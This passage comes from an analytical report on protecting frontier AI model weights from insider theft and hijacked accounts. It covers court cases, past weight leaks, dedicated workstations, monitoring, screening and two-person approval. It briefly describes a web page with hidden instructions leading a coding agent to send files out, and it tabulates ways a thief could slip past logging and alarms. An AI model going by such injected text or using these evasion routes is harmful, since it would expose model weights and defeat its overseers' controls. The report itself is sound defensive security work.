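xAI claimed that Li admitted the theft in meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. It also claimed that he changed the password of the most important account on the day it confronted him and later said he couldn't remember it. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts temporarily for examination and barred him from working on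 generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and the judge left open whether he could refuse parts of the order under his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

This was an emergency order, not a finding that Li was liable, and xAI's suit against him was still pending in June 2026. The dispute also shows how little a company can do after files leave its systems, because a court can order someone to hand over accounts and devices but can't confirm that no other copy exists.

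In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reported that xAI cited eight people OpenAI had recruited, and accused Li and one other of copying source code to personal devices. According to Courthouse News, the second person's files allegedly included a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed xAI's plans and contracts. These reports also don't mention weights.

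Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version permanently in June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI said Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The rulings concerned OpenAI's responsibility and didn't settle whether the former employees had stolen anything.

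Source code and design documents are much easier to take than a frontier model's weights. Ding could pass text through a notes application, but nobody could move a terabyte that way. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. These cases are good evidence that employees at AI companies may be willing to steal, or at least that companies have reason to fear it, but weaker evidence that someone could take a frontier model by the same methods.

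### Leaks of actual weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. No confirmed theft of a frontier company's weights appears to have become public since. The court cases of 2026 concern chip designs, software and business information, not model weights.

Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to outside researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the model. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible, and no prosecution has followed. The source was most likely an approved recipient, or someone who got the files from one, rather than a Meta researcher or administrator.

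The Mistral leak of early 2024 was similar. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had released a compressed version of an older model. RAND described such events as leaks, which is more accurate than calling them theft, because the companies had deliberately shared the files. Neither company could have prevented its leak by putting its own researchers on dedicated workstations. The decision to give outsiders the weights mattered more, since a service that returned only the model's outputs would have kept the files inside the company.

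### What colleagues notice

Two lawsuits and a handful of leaks are too few to reveal much about disloyal insiders in general, but the US Defense Department has a longer history of such cases. One of its studies examined cases from 1985 to 2017 in which employees were convicted of taking protected material out of the department. Colleagues had noticed concerning behaviour in almost 40 percent of them.

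That result gives companies a reason to make it easy for staff to raise a concern. But in about 60 percent of the cases, colleagues either noticed nothing or left no record of what they noticed. Colleagues who do notice something may also not understand what it means. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew that he was away from the office and helped him anyway.

More seriously, the study covers only people who were caught and convicted. Concerning behaviour may have helped investigators find some of them, in which case the figure would be lower among thieves who escaped. The figure also doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, one of whom is a thief, and colleagues notice something worrying about 5 percent of the honest ones. The company would have about 50 innocent suspects and only a 40 percent chance that the thief was also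 a suspect.

Military and civilian defence staff also differ from AI researchers. Many hold security clearances and have been trained to watch for spies, while researchers change employers often and discuss their work with people at rival companies. Job offers from competitors are so common in the field that one would be a poor warning sign. Watching colleagues for warning signs also doesn't help with a hijacked account, because its owner has done nothing for them to notice.

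### What the known cases leave out

The public record omits thefts that nobody detected. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company has no missing file to notice. Google found Ding's earlier uploads after he made another and appeared in public as the head of a start-up. If he had stopped in May 2023 and stayed out of sight, Google might never have looked for them. A spy who used a stolen model quietly would give a company even less reason to investigate.

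Companies may also keep a theft secret for fear of alarming investors or revealing a weakness. Court records probably over-represent employees who left for a competitor, because the employer has someone to sue and a commercial reason to do it. They contain much less about hijacked accounts, where the victim often can't identify the intruder. The absence of a confirmed theft could mean that security is good, that nobody has made a serious attempt, or that successful attempts remain unknown.

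These cases also cannot show whether researchers or administrators are more likely to cause a theft. They involve a data-centre software engineer, a researcher who trained models, an engineer with keys to a password company's backups, and outside recipients of weights. A comparison would require knowing how many people in each job had access, how long they had it, and how many stole something or lost control of an account. Without those numbers, even a long list of thefts by researchers would prove little, because researchers far outnumber administrators.

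## Dedicated workstations and restricted browsing

A dedicated workstation is a locked-down computer used only for sensitive work, with no general email or web browsing. It is meant to stop an outsider from reaching the weights through a loyal researcher's computer. This precaution assumes that any other computer in the company could be compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, considers it reasonable to assume that attackers could take over at least one ordinary account and workstation on a large internet-connected network. Its advice is about protecting sensitive accounts after that has happened. Even security specialists lose control of devices. RAND cites an attack that put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, an antivirus company.

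### From a web page to the weights

A researcher's ordinary laptop handles material from strangers all day. A malicious web page can exploit a flaw in the browser, and a malicious attachment can exploit one in the program that opens it. A malicious software package may not need a flaw, because using a package means running its author's code. Researchers install packages constantly, and each one can bring in others they never chose. One of RAND's examples is from December 2022, when attackers compromised the chain of packages that PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for training models, depends on.

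Once on the laptop, the attacker can wait for the researcher to log in to the cluster, the group of machines that holds the weights. A hardware security key doesn't prevent this. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, part of its current guide to protecting administrators, warns that after the security check, an attacker who controls the computer can steal the data that keeps the researcher logged in or insert malicious code into the session.

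An attacker who compromises a researcher's laptop can act from it with the researcher's permissions. Just-in-time access shortens the period in which this can happen but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can wait for a colleague to approve the researcher's request and then take over the session.

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes authorised exercises in which IBM's security testers started with a phishing message, gained access to a data scientist's workstation, and from there reached a client's model files.

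### Where the workstation breaks the chain

A dedicated workstation removes most of the ways an attacker could get onto the machine. In Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story*, the strictest type of computer has no email, blocks every web address that isn't on an approved list and runs only approved applications. Its user has no administrator rights. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* also rules out wireless networks and external USB devices. The researcher keeps an ordinary laptop for everything else. An attacker may still take over that laptop, but can't capture a cluster login there because the researcher never logs in to the cluster from it.

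Dedicated workstations add little security unless the cluster refuses connections from every other computer. Microsoft tells organisations to configure their most sensitive servers this way. Without that rule, an attacker with a stolen password could log in from their own machine, and a researcher in a hurry could use an ordinary laptop.

If an attacker gets onto the workstation, its firewall should limit where they can send data. Microsoft recommends blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic by default. It also recommends wiping and rebuilding a compromised workstation instead of trying to repair it.

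Even with dedicated workstations, an attacker could still compromise one of the approved websites, or the system that installs software on all the workstations. Unlike most administrators, researchers also run large amounts of other people's code on the cluster itself. A malicious package installed there runs beside the weights, no matter which computer the researcher used to install it. A dedicated workstation doesn't prevent this, so the company also has to control what software runs on the cluster and where that software can send data.

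### Why a secure server can't rescue an insecure laptop

A cheaper arrangement lets the researcher use an ordinary laptop and routes its connection through a jump server, a guarded machine between users and a protected system. But the session still begins on the laptop, so an attacker who controls the laptop can watch the screen and type commands into the secure session, and the jump server will pass them on as the researcher's own.

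Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* describes the clean source principle, which requires anything that can control a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself, because whoever controls the first can control the second. A laptop that sends commands to the cluster therefore needs protection as strong as the cluster's, and so does the jump server between them. Microsoft warns elsewhere that a target is only as secure as the intermediary in front of it.

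DWP requires a "browse-down" design, in which people administer a system from a device they trust more than the system. A researcher on a secure machine can safely open a remote session on a less trusted one, provided the session carries only screen images and keystrokes. If the researcher instead connects from the less trusted machine to the secure one, an attacker on the less trusted machine can control the secure one.

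Microsoft, citing its experience of investigating incidents, disagrees with some vendors of access-management software who argue that their products make up for a weak device. Jump servers are still useful because they can record every session and block file transfers, and DWP requires them for remote administration at its two less sensitive tiers. If the cluster also blocks outgoing data, an attacker on the researcher's laptop may be able to look at the weights and run jobs on them but not get them out, though that protection comes from the block on outgoing data rather than the jump server.

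### How strict a researcher's computer should be

Microsoft describes three types of work computer, which differ mainly in how much freedom the user keeps:

| | Enterprise | Specialised | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and general browsing | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Web addresses | Most allowed | Most allowed | Blocked unless approved |
| Installing one's own applications | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
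| Intended users | Most staff, including general developers | People in sensitive or high-impact roles | People whose accounts could seriously damage the organisation |

The right level for a researcher with raw checkpoint access depends on which part of Microsoft's guidance one follows. The planning guide reserves the privileged level for people who administer the systems that control everything else, which would leave the researcher at the specialised level. But the device guidance assigns the strictest computer to roles whose compromise would have "a significant or material impact on the organization". Losing a frontier model would surely have such an impact, so under that guidance the researcher would need the strictest computer.

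Government rules also concern administrators, so they don't resolve this. DWP requires dedicated workstations by default for its two most sensitive tiers. According to Microsoft's compliance guide, Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures, requires them for administrative work at the top two of its three maturity levels.

The specialised level would be a poor compromise for researchers. It stops them from installing software, which they do all the time, but still allows email and open web browsing, through which many attacks arrive. Microsoft's planning guide offers a better approach by applying security levels to routes of access as well as to people. A researcher who opened a frontier checkpoint twice a month could then use a dedicated workstation on those two occasions and an ordinary laptop for small experimental models.

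### Three designs

The simplest design gives the researcher two physical machines. Malicious software on the ordinary laptop has no direct path to the dedicated workstation, and the user can easily tell the two apart. However, the researcher has to carry both computers and can't copy text from one to the other. Microsoft concedes that separate machines are inconvenient but calls them necessary for accounts that could damage most of an organisation's resources. If staff start moving files between the two on a USB stick, malicious software could again reach the dedicated workstation.

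One machine can also hold several isolated compartments. The operating system Qubes OS runs each activity in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs. A malicious page might take over the browsing compartment, but to reach the others, the attacker would need a flaw in the software that separates them or a user who moves an infected file across. The researcher carries one laptop and can copy text between compartments with a deliberate extra step. However, all the compartments depend on the same hardware and separating software, and users have to keep track of which window belongs to which compartment.

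Ordinary work has to go in the compartments, with nothing risky running in the system underneath. The reverse arrangement, a "secure" virtual machine on an ordinary laptop, breaks the clean source principle, because an attacker who takes over the laptop controls everything running on it.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that frontier AI researchers use thin terminals, laptops that would only check the user's identity and open a connection to the company's research environment. The laptops would have no USB, printer or external display connection, so information could reach the user only through the screen. All files and programs would stay on the company's machines. The company could watch for unusual activity and remotely lock a suspicious terminal.

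This design suits researchers better than people in many other professions because researchers already do their heavy computing on remote machines. RAND forbids storing weights on laptops from SL2 upwards, so a researcher who follows its benchmarks needs little from a laptop beyond a screen, a keyboard and a secure connection. The drawbacks are that work stops when the connection drops, typing may lag, and any tool the researcher wants has to be available on the remote machine.

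A company can also host the locked-down workstation in the cloud, which Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests when physical machines cost too much. But if the researcher opens it from an ordinary laptop, an attacker who has compromised the laptop can control the workstation. The researcher needs a clean device to connect from, and a basic laptop costs little compared with the value of a frontier model.

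### RAND's rules for devices and applications

RAND's SL4 benchmark sets two demanding rules for researchers' computers.

RAND says every device with sensitive access must have a "vastly more limited attack surface" than a standard operating system. The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to exploit, such as programs, network services and physical ports. RAND's examples are QubesOS, the Chromebook (a simple laptop built around a web browser) and Bottlerocket (a stripped-down operating system for servers). RAND also says such devices are easier to monitor. A computer that does only a few things produces fewer false alarms, so the security team can investigate anything unexpected.

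Unlike Microsoft's strictest level, RAND's rule doesn't mention a ban on web browsing. A company could satisfy the rule's wording with a well-configured Chromebook that can still open any website, but an attacker who took over the browser might be able to use the researcher's logged-in session. Companies that want to stop the attack described above also need to restrict browsing.

These devices may also run only trusted applications. At SL3, a company must track all installed software and block programs it knows to be a problem. At SL4, it must block everything it hasn't approved. Approval requires a thorough security review, unless there is an important business need.

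RAND warned that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review because they have so many dependencies (other packages they need to run). A reviewer who checks only the main package approves a lot of code that nobody has read. SL4 also requires evidence of how each piece of software was built, but RAND notes that the standard for this evidence doesn't cover dependencies or rule out deliberately malicious code from the supplier. Securing the platforms, or building a replacement, would take "a very significant effort".

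A frontier company could hardly train models without a machine-learning platform, so it would presumably allow one on researchers' workstations under the exception for business need. The exception would then cover some of the most complicated software the company uses. It is more sensible to keep the platform off the workstation, which could then be a thin terminal with a very short list of approved applications. The platform would run on the cluster, where the company should assume that some of the platform's code may be hostile and restrict where it can send data.

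### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a frontier model became worse at mathematics between two checkpoints. They have an ordinary laptop and a thin terminal connected to a research environment that has no internet access. Most of the day's tasks divide between the two:

| Task | What stays on the ordinary laptop | What the company could mirror inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Open-ended searching and files from unfamiliar websites | A searchable copy of the main paper archives |
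| Installing a package | Finding it and reading about it | A library of approved packages |
| Using an AI coding assistant | Any assistant that browses the web or runs on another company's servers | The company's own model, without web access |
| Plotting results | Nothing, unless the plot is for outsiders | Plotting software beside the data |
| Messaging colleagues | Email, outside contacts, links and attachments | A text-only internal chat |

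Reading papers is the easiest task to move from the dedicated workstation to an ordinary laptop. Researchers lose little by doing so, except when they want to copy a formula or a block of code into an experiment. A mirrored archive accessible from the workstation would help with that, but someone would first have to convert the papers to a safe format, since a PDF can contain malicious code.

They then need a package for comparing the two checkpoints. Installation takes no longer than usual if the internal library has it, but otherwise they have to request it and wait for a review. Given RAND's warning, the company can't realistically inspect every line of every dependency. But it can keep a fixed copy of each version, so that nobody receives a malicious update automatically, and hold back new releases for a few days in case someone else finds a problem.

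The coding assistant is a harder case. An AI agent that can both browse the web and run commands on the cluster makes the same attack possible without an infected laptop, because a web page with hidden instructions might cause it to send files out. The browsing restriction therefore has to apply to the researcher's agents too. One agent could search the web from the ordinary laptop while another edits code inside the environment, with the researcher reading anything that passes between them. DWP's rules for privileged users also require the organisation to approve any such agent, log its actions, and trace them to a named person and a unique agent identity. Frontier AI companies are unusually well placed to keep an assistant inside the environment because they make the models.

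Plotting barely changes, because the researcher can look at the graph through the terminal. Using the graph in a talk requires transferring it out of the environment, but a graph is tiny compared with a model. A quarter of the weights of a 1-terabyte model, reduced to 4 bits each, would still be as large as about 300,000 graphs of 200 kilobytes. The company could let small images through automatically if it kept a running total of their size.

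Moving text between the environment and the ordinary laptop causes frequent small interruptions. A researcher who wants to search for an error message online has to retype it on the laptop. If a colleague sends a fix by chat, the code has to come in through the company's code repository, where someone can review it. The company can reduce these interruptions with a one-way tool that sends short pieces of text from the environment to the laptop.

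How much time researchers lose to these restrictions depends largely on the quality of the mirrored services. That quality also affects security. Microsoft warns that overly strict controls drive users to work outside the approved systems. Photographing an error message does little harm, but setting up an unofficial connection between the two environments could defeat the purpose of separating them.

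### Disloyal researchers

A dedicated workstation does little against a disloyal researcher, who doesn't need to break in because the company has given them the computer and permission to use the files. If the cluster can send data to the outside world, the researcher can use the workstation to start a cluster job that sends the weights out.

Blocking unapproved web addresses on Linwei Ding's computer would probably have prevented his uploads of Google's files, though he could still have photographed design documents on the screen. Nobody could steal a frontier model by photographing a screen, so a thin terminal with no ports does protect the weights from being copied through a researcher's laptop. They could still be copied through the cluster's own connections.

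The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, recommends different measures against malicious insiders who take data, including limiting and monitoring access to sensitive files and controlling external storage devices. RAND's benchmarks make a similar distinction. SL3, the first level to cover insider threats, focuses on who can use the weights and through what software. Strict device rules begin only at SL4, where the attackers include state-sponsored hackers. A company that mainly fears its own staff should therefore work on access and software controls before strict device rules.

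### How good the evidence is

There is little quantitative evidence that dedicated workstations reduce breaches. No published study appears to compare breach rates at similar organisations with and without them, for researchers or administrators. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious breaches are rare and organisations that buy these workstations usually adopt other controls at the same time.

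Microsoft bases its advice on nearly a decade of responding to attacks on privileged accounts. It says network security and firewalls consistently failed to detect or stop the attackers in those cases. That experience is good evidence of how attackers get in, but much weaker evidence of how often a dedicated workstation keeps them out, because incident responders mostly see organisations whose defences failed. Microsoft also sells the operating system and the management and monitoring software that its design uses.

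RAND based its device rules on interviews and written sources, not trials. Its experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones mattered most. They disagreed most about the higher levels, where these rules appear.

The LastPass breach suggests that dedicated workstations can block some attacks. A dedicated workstation wouldn't have had the media software that the attacker exploited, and a rule against using other devices would have stopped the engineer from opening the work vault on a home computer. But one case can't show how often attackers would have found another way in.

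A frontier company could produce better evidence itself by giving professional testers control of several researchers' ordinary laptops and asking them to steal a dummy checkpoint, then repeating the exercise after moving those researchers to dedicated workstations. The test would show whether the workstations block the route they are supposed to block and which shortcuts researchers have left open, though not how many real attacks the company will face.

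## Monitoring, screening and second-person approval

Even the most secure workstation can't stop a disloyal researcher from misusing a checkpoint. A company can also monitor what researchers do with the weights, screen researchers for trustworthiness, and require a colleague's approval before the riskiest steps. Some of these measures can also help against hijacked accounts, because an intruder may behave differently from the account's owner.

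### What a company can record

| Record | What it can show | How a thief might escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access to checkpoints | Which account opened or copied which file, and when | By taking a file their real work requires |
| Commands and code | What a program did with the weights | By hiding a few lines in a long training script |
| Data leaving the environment | How much went out, and where | By sending small amounts to a familiar destination |
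| Activity on the workstation | Programs opened, sites visited, devices plugged in | By working through the cluster instead |

RAND asks for a log of access to the weights even at SL1, its lowest level. By SL3, security staff also inspect a sample of what goes into and out of the systems holding the weights, and software checks for jumps in the amount of data, unusually long connections and model outputs that no human could read.

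The monitoring software has to add up each user's behaviour over many sessions. A thief could reduce a 1-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes and take it over a year at 1 gigabyte per working day, and no single day would look odd.

Companies can also record what people ask a model and what it answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends this because an internal model can generate legally controlled information on demand, which a log of file access would miss. Such a record shows what someone got out of the model, but not whether they copied the model itself.

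Monitoring can focus on the weights or on the person. Monitoring the weights means recording all access to the files, whether by a researcher, an administrator, an intruder or an AI agent, but not employees' other activity. Monitoring the person means tracking an employee's messages, browsing, travel and perhaps finances. This might give a warning before the employee tries to misuse their access, but it does little to detect a hijacked account.

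Monitoring the person is also much more intrusive than logging access to a checkpoint. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) treats tracking of private thoughts, feelings and bodily signals, a category that includes personal email, as the most invasive kind, followed by tracking of location and then of task performance. A log of who opened a checkpoint belongs at the mild end of that scale.

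### Why research is harder to monitor than administration

An administrator's sensitive work usually starts with a request, for example to replace a failed disk or create an account for a new employee. A reviewer can compare what the administrator did with the request, and has probably seen the same task many times.

Unusual activity is weak evidence of misuse by researchers, because their job is to try new things. A researcher might open 40 checkpoints in one night to find out when a model acquired an ability, though the same behavior would look alarming in most jobs. Comparing researchers with their own past behavior is unreliable because a new project can change their habits overnight, and comparing them with colleagues is unreliable because colleagues work on different things. The size of a transfer doesn't help much either, since large transfers are routine.

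RAND's SL4 benchmark requires every communication with the protected systems to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. Staff then either add the new behaviour to the set or treat it as a breach. RAND accepts that a company may not be able to do this for all its systems. It is difficult where researchers write their own code, because the set would never be complete.

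Some signals remain useful even in research. A training job may need to send a terabyte to another of the company's clusters, but not to a private cloud account. Monitoring where data goes should therefore produce fewer false alarms than monitoring who reads what.

Administrators' actions are easier to interpret than researchers', but administrators may control the logs that record them. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network.

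### How false alarms swamp real ones

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each log in to the research cluster 250 times a year, for a total of 250,000 sessions. If its monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent sessions, it will raise about 250 false alarms a year. If one session is malicious and the software catches it, only one of about 251 alarms that year will be real.

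The company could still investigate every alarm. At about one alarm per working day and two hours each, the investigations would take 500 hours a year, less than a third of one person's time. But an investigator who has heard 200 innocent explanations will probably expect the next one to be innocent too. If the alarms fall at random, about 22 percent of the researchers will come under suspicion at least once a year.

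An alert may also come too late to stop a fast transfer, so the software could block each flagged session until someone reviews it. That would interrupt innocent work 250 times a year, or once every four years for the average researcher, which seems acceptable to protect a frontier model.

The company can improve the odds by giving fewer people access or by narrowing what they may do. If researchers choose from approved jobs with fixed destinations, the software can flag everything else and will make fewer mistakes about normal work. The table assumes that this cuts the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its former level, and that one session a year is still malicious:

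| Researchers with access | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 250 | 0.4 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 5 | 17 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.001 percent | 2.5 | 29 percent |
| 20 | 0.001 percent | 0.05 | 95 percent |

The rows with 20 researchers overstate the chance that an alarm is real when the threat is disloyal staff. If every researcher is equally likely to turn disloyal, cutting their number from 1,000 to 20 also makes a malicious session 50 times rarer, so that chance doesn't change. The company still benefits, because it has fewer potential thieves and can spend days on each of its five alarms. The rows are more realistic for an outsider determined to steal the model, who will attack whichever accounts still have access.

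If each researcher's AI agents open ten sessions for every one the researcher opens, the same false-alarm rate produces 2,500 more false alarms a year.

A company can also set a trap that honest staff have no reason to touch. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens it. This should cause very few false alarms, but RAND reports that many experts think such traps are ineffective. The trap would probably work better against an intruder exploring the network than against a researcher who knows where the real checkpoint is.

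### Screening the person

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security methods to AI, distinguishes checks made before an organisation trusts someone from those made afterward. Estimates by RAND's experts suggest why a company needs both. The experts put a cybercrime syndicate's chance of successfully bribing or extorting an insider at 60 to 80 percent, but its chance of getting its own candidate hired at no more than 20 percent. For the top-priority operations of the most capable states, they put the chances of successful bribery, extortion and hiring each above 80 percent. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, not counts of real attacks. If they are roughly right, hiring checks miss most of the danger from criminals, who are more likely to succeed by corrupting existing staff.

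At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The rule covers both researchers and administrators. RAND also recommends telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, and says that having them sign a statement acknowledging this seems to improve compliance.

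SL4 adds a programme like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Their commanders keep reassessing whether each person is fit for the work and can remove anyone who becomes unreliable, for example because of a health or personal problem. RAND's version would cover everyone with direct access to the weights and include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

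Under screening, a researcher could lose access to their main project because of debt or a mental breakdown. That prospect might lead some people to hide the problems the company most needs to know about. Many scientists would also resist such scrutiny on principle. A company could reduce the incentive to hide problems by promising that people who report them will keep their pay and get other work.

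RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests at SL4. It is unsure how well such tests predict who will misbehave, but says that at least some forms have deterred misconduct.

Experts disagree about how often to repeat screening. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for rescreening every 18 months in the lowest of its five tiers and every 13 months in the highest. That is less often than RAND calls for at SL3, although the draft standard is meant for a higher level of security. *Personnel Screening* also requires an extra check when continuous monitoring turns up something worrying or when someone moves to a more sensitive role. No published evidence appears to show which interval works better.

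A private company also can't search government intelligence files, so even a thorough check might miss a foreign agent with a clean record. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help. The leaders interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* wanted vetting designed for sensitive AI work, but they didn't rank it among their top ten priorities.

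Under RAND's SL5, nobody, however well vetted, may interact with the system unless other trusted and authorised staff are present, so security does not rely on any one person's loyalty. This at least doubles the staff time each session takes. The rule works only if the second person understands what they are watching, since a few harmful lines of code can look much like the rest.

### Approving a copy

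Second-person approval takes less of a colleague's time, because the colleague is needed only for particular actions. Copying a checkpoint is a good candidate for this requirement, since few researchers need to do it and a stray copy can do lasting harm.

Suppose a researcher needs a frontier checkpoint in another data centre for an experiment. They submit a request that names the file, the destination and the reason. A colleague who knows the project checks that the experiment needs the full weights, then phones the researcher to confirm that they made the request. The system gives a copying program permission to make one copy, to that destination, within four hours. The permission then expires, even if unused, and the company adds any new copy to its register. The researcher never gets permission to read the file directly.

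Second-person approval makes theft harder for both disloyal researchers and outsiders using hijacked accounts. The researcher has to give a false reason to someone able to judge it, and the outsider has to get past the phone call. Just-in-time access without a second person's approval would not stop either attacker.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also rules out persistent access for anyone and requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it goes ahead. RAND admits this review may cause a significant delay.

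Approval becomes a formality if people have to give it too often. If 200 researchers each made two requests a week, an approver would receive 80 per working day. At five minutes each, these would take more than six and a half hours. The approver would soon start approving them without checking. If only the 20 people in RAND's limit could ask for copies, and each did so once a month, the approver would see about one request per working day and could examine it properly. Approval is therefore a poor control for everyday actions such as opening a checkpoint, at least in a company where many people do it.

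Two people can also collude. Suppose 20 people can approve one another's requests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. If a disloyal requester can choose the approver, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one of the other 19 is disloyal too. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a disloyal one falls to 0.1 percent. Friends may also approve requests as a favour without knowing they are helping a thief, much as a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him at Google. Random selection helps with that too, though it may pick someone who doesn't know the project.

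An outsider who has hijacked two accounts can make a request from one and approve it from the other. RAND addresses this at SL4 by requiring at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. This prevents an attacker from doing both overnight and gives other staff time to notice the change. A company could impose the same wait on non-urgent copying of the weights.

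Standing exceptions are probably the most dangerous weakness, because they let people bypass approval. Experts told RAND that some organisations give some staff "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance. This access can include every relevant encryption key, and the people who hold it may work in the legal department and know little about computer security. Approval software can also have exceptions, such as a button that forces a change through without review.

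At SL5, RAND would abolish emergency access to the keys, so a company that lost a key would permanently lose the data it protected. Few companies would risk their best model that way. A more practical rule would keep emergency access but require two people to use it, with an immediate alert to the security team and permission that expires within hours.

### Does monitoring deter misconduct or harm work?

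Most research on workplace monitoring concerns how well people work and how they feel about being watched, not whether they steal. Ravid and colleagues combined 73 independent samples with 17,512 people in total. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples. Both reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

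| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, not significant | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05, not significant | −0.01, no relationship found |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | 0.34 | Not among the main outcomes |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Not among the main outcomes | 0.09 |

Both analyses found that monitored people report slightly more stress. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in stress between people. The privacy result is larger but much less certain, because it comes from only four studies.

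The last row is the closest these analyses come to measuring deterrence, and it shows a small positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour. Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues. In the theories Siegel and colleagues discuss, monitoring might discourage misconduct by making it easier to detect, or employees might take it as a sign of distrust and retaliate. The correlation fits the second theory slightly better. But companies may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, which would produce the same correlation in workplace studies.

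These findings may not apply well to AI researchers. Much of the fieldwork took place in call centres, where employers closely measure standardised work, and one laboratory study had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring in real jobs, so the harm to researchers could be greater than the average effects reported. But performance targets seemed to make the effects worse, and employers can log checkpoint access without setting any.

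The stated purpose of monitoring may matter too. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and performance when the purpose was administrative or meant to keep people and organisations safe. When employers gave no purpose, the correlation was −0.07 and not statistically significant. The analysis grouped loss prevention with performance appraisal, and monitoring for these purposes was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20). Protecting model weights could count as either safety or loss prevention, so researchers may react differently depending on whether they think the company is guarding a dangerous model or checking up on them.

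None of this shows whether monitoring deters someone from stealing a frontier model. Such thefts are too rare to study statistically, and a thief who expects to make a fortune may not respond to monitoring like an employee tempted to waste time. There is better evidence that monitoring causes some stress than that it prevents theft. The main reason to log access to the weights is therefore to detect theft and investigate it afterward.

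Openness about monitoring is good for morale but can conflict with security. Ravid and colleagues conclude that employers who monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect better staff attitudes. At SL3, RAND also wants employees to know that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, since monitoring cannot deter people who don't know about it. But at SL4 it adds several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A company can serve both aims by telling staff what kinds of data it collects and why, while keeping secret where the traps are and what sets off an alarm.

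### Legal limits

The law sometimes requires this openness. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* reports that Connecticut, Delaware and New York make employers disclose electronic monitoring. A company can comply without revealing exactly how its alarms work.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* page names three laws in California and Illinois that might make the monitoring in its draft standard impractical:

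- **The California Privacy Rights Act** gives employees, like customers, rights over the personal information a company holds about them. It also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.
- **California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act** regulates background reports by outside agencies on matters such as a person's character. Employers generally need to notify the person and get written consent.
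- **Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act** requires written notice and consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets individuals sue.

None of these laws bans monitoring or vetting outright, and they affect monitoring of the person much more than monitoring of the weights. A company can easily justify recording which account copied a checkpoint, but would find it harder to justify searching a researcher's personal messages for mentions of debt. The California law on background reports could complicate RAND's six-monthly screening, because a company that uses an outside agency may need new consent each time. The Illinois law matters to companies that scan the fingerprints of staff there when they enter a secure room, or their faces when they use a workstation.

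The SL5 Task Force also hasn't settled how to screen foreign staff and overseas offices to an equivalent standard. Countries differ in what records they keep and what they let an employer see, so the same check may reveal much less about a researcher who has lived in three countries than about one who has always lived in California. A company that excluded everyone it couldn't check would lose much of the field's talent.

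## Limiting what can be extracted instead of restricting the researcher

A company can also redesign its systems so that researchers can work with the weights but have no practical way to take them, for example by capping outgoing data. Researchers with raw access resemble administrators mainly in their power to steal the model, so removing that power also removes most of the case for administrator-grade controls. A cap slows down anyone using the account, whether an outsider, a disloyal employee or a misbehaving AI agent, whereas dedicated workstations work mainly against outsiders and background checks mainly against disloyal staff.

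### Three ways to work with the weights

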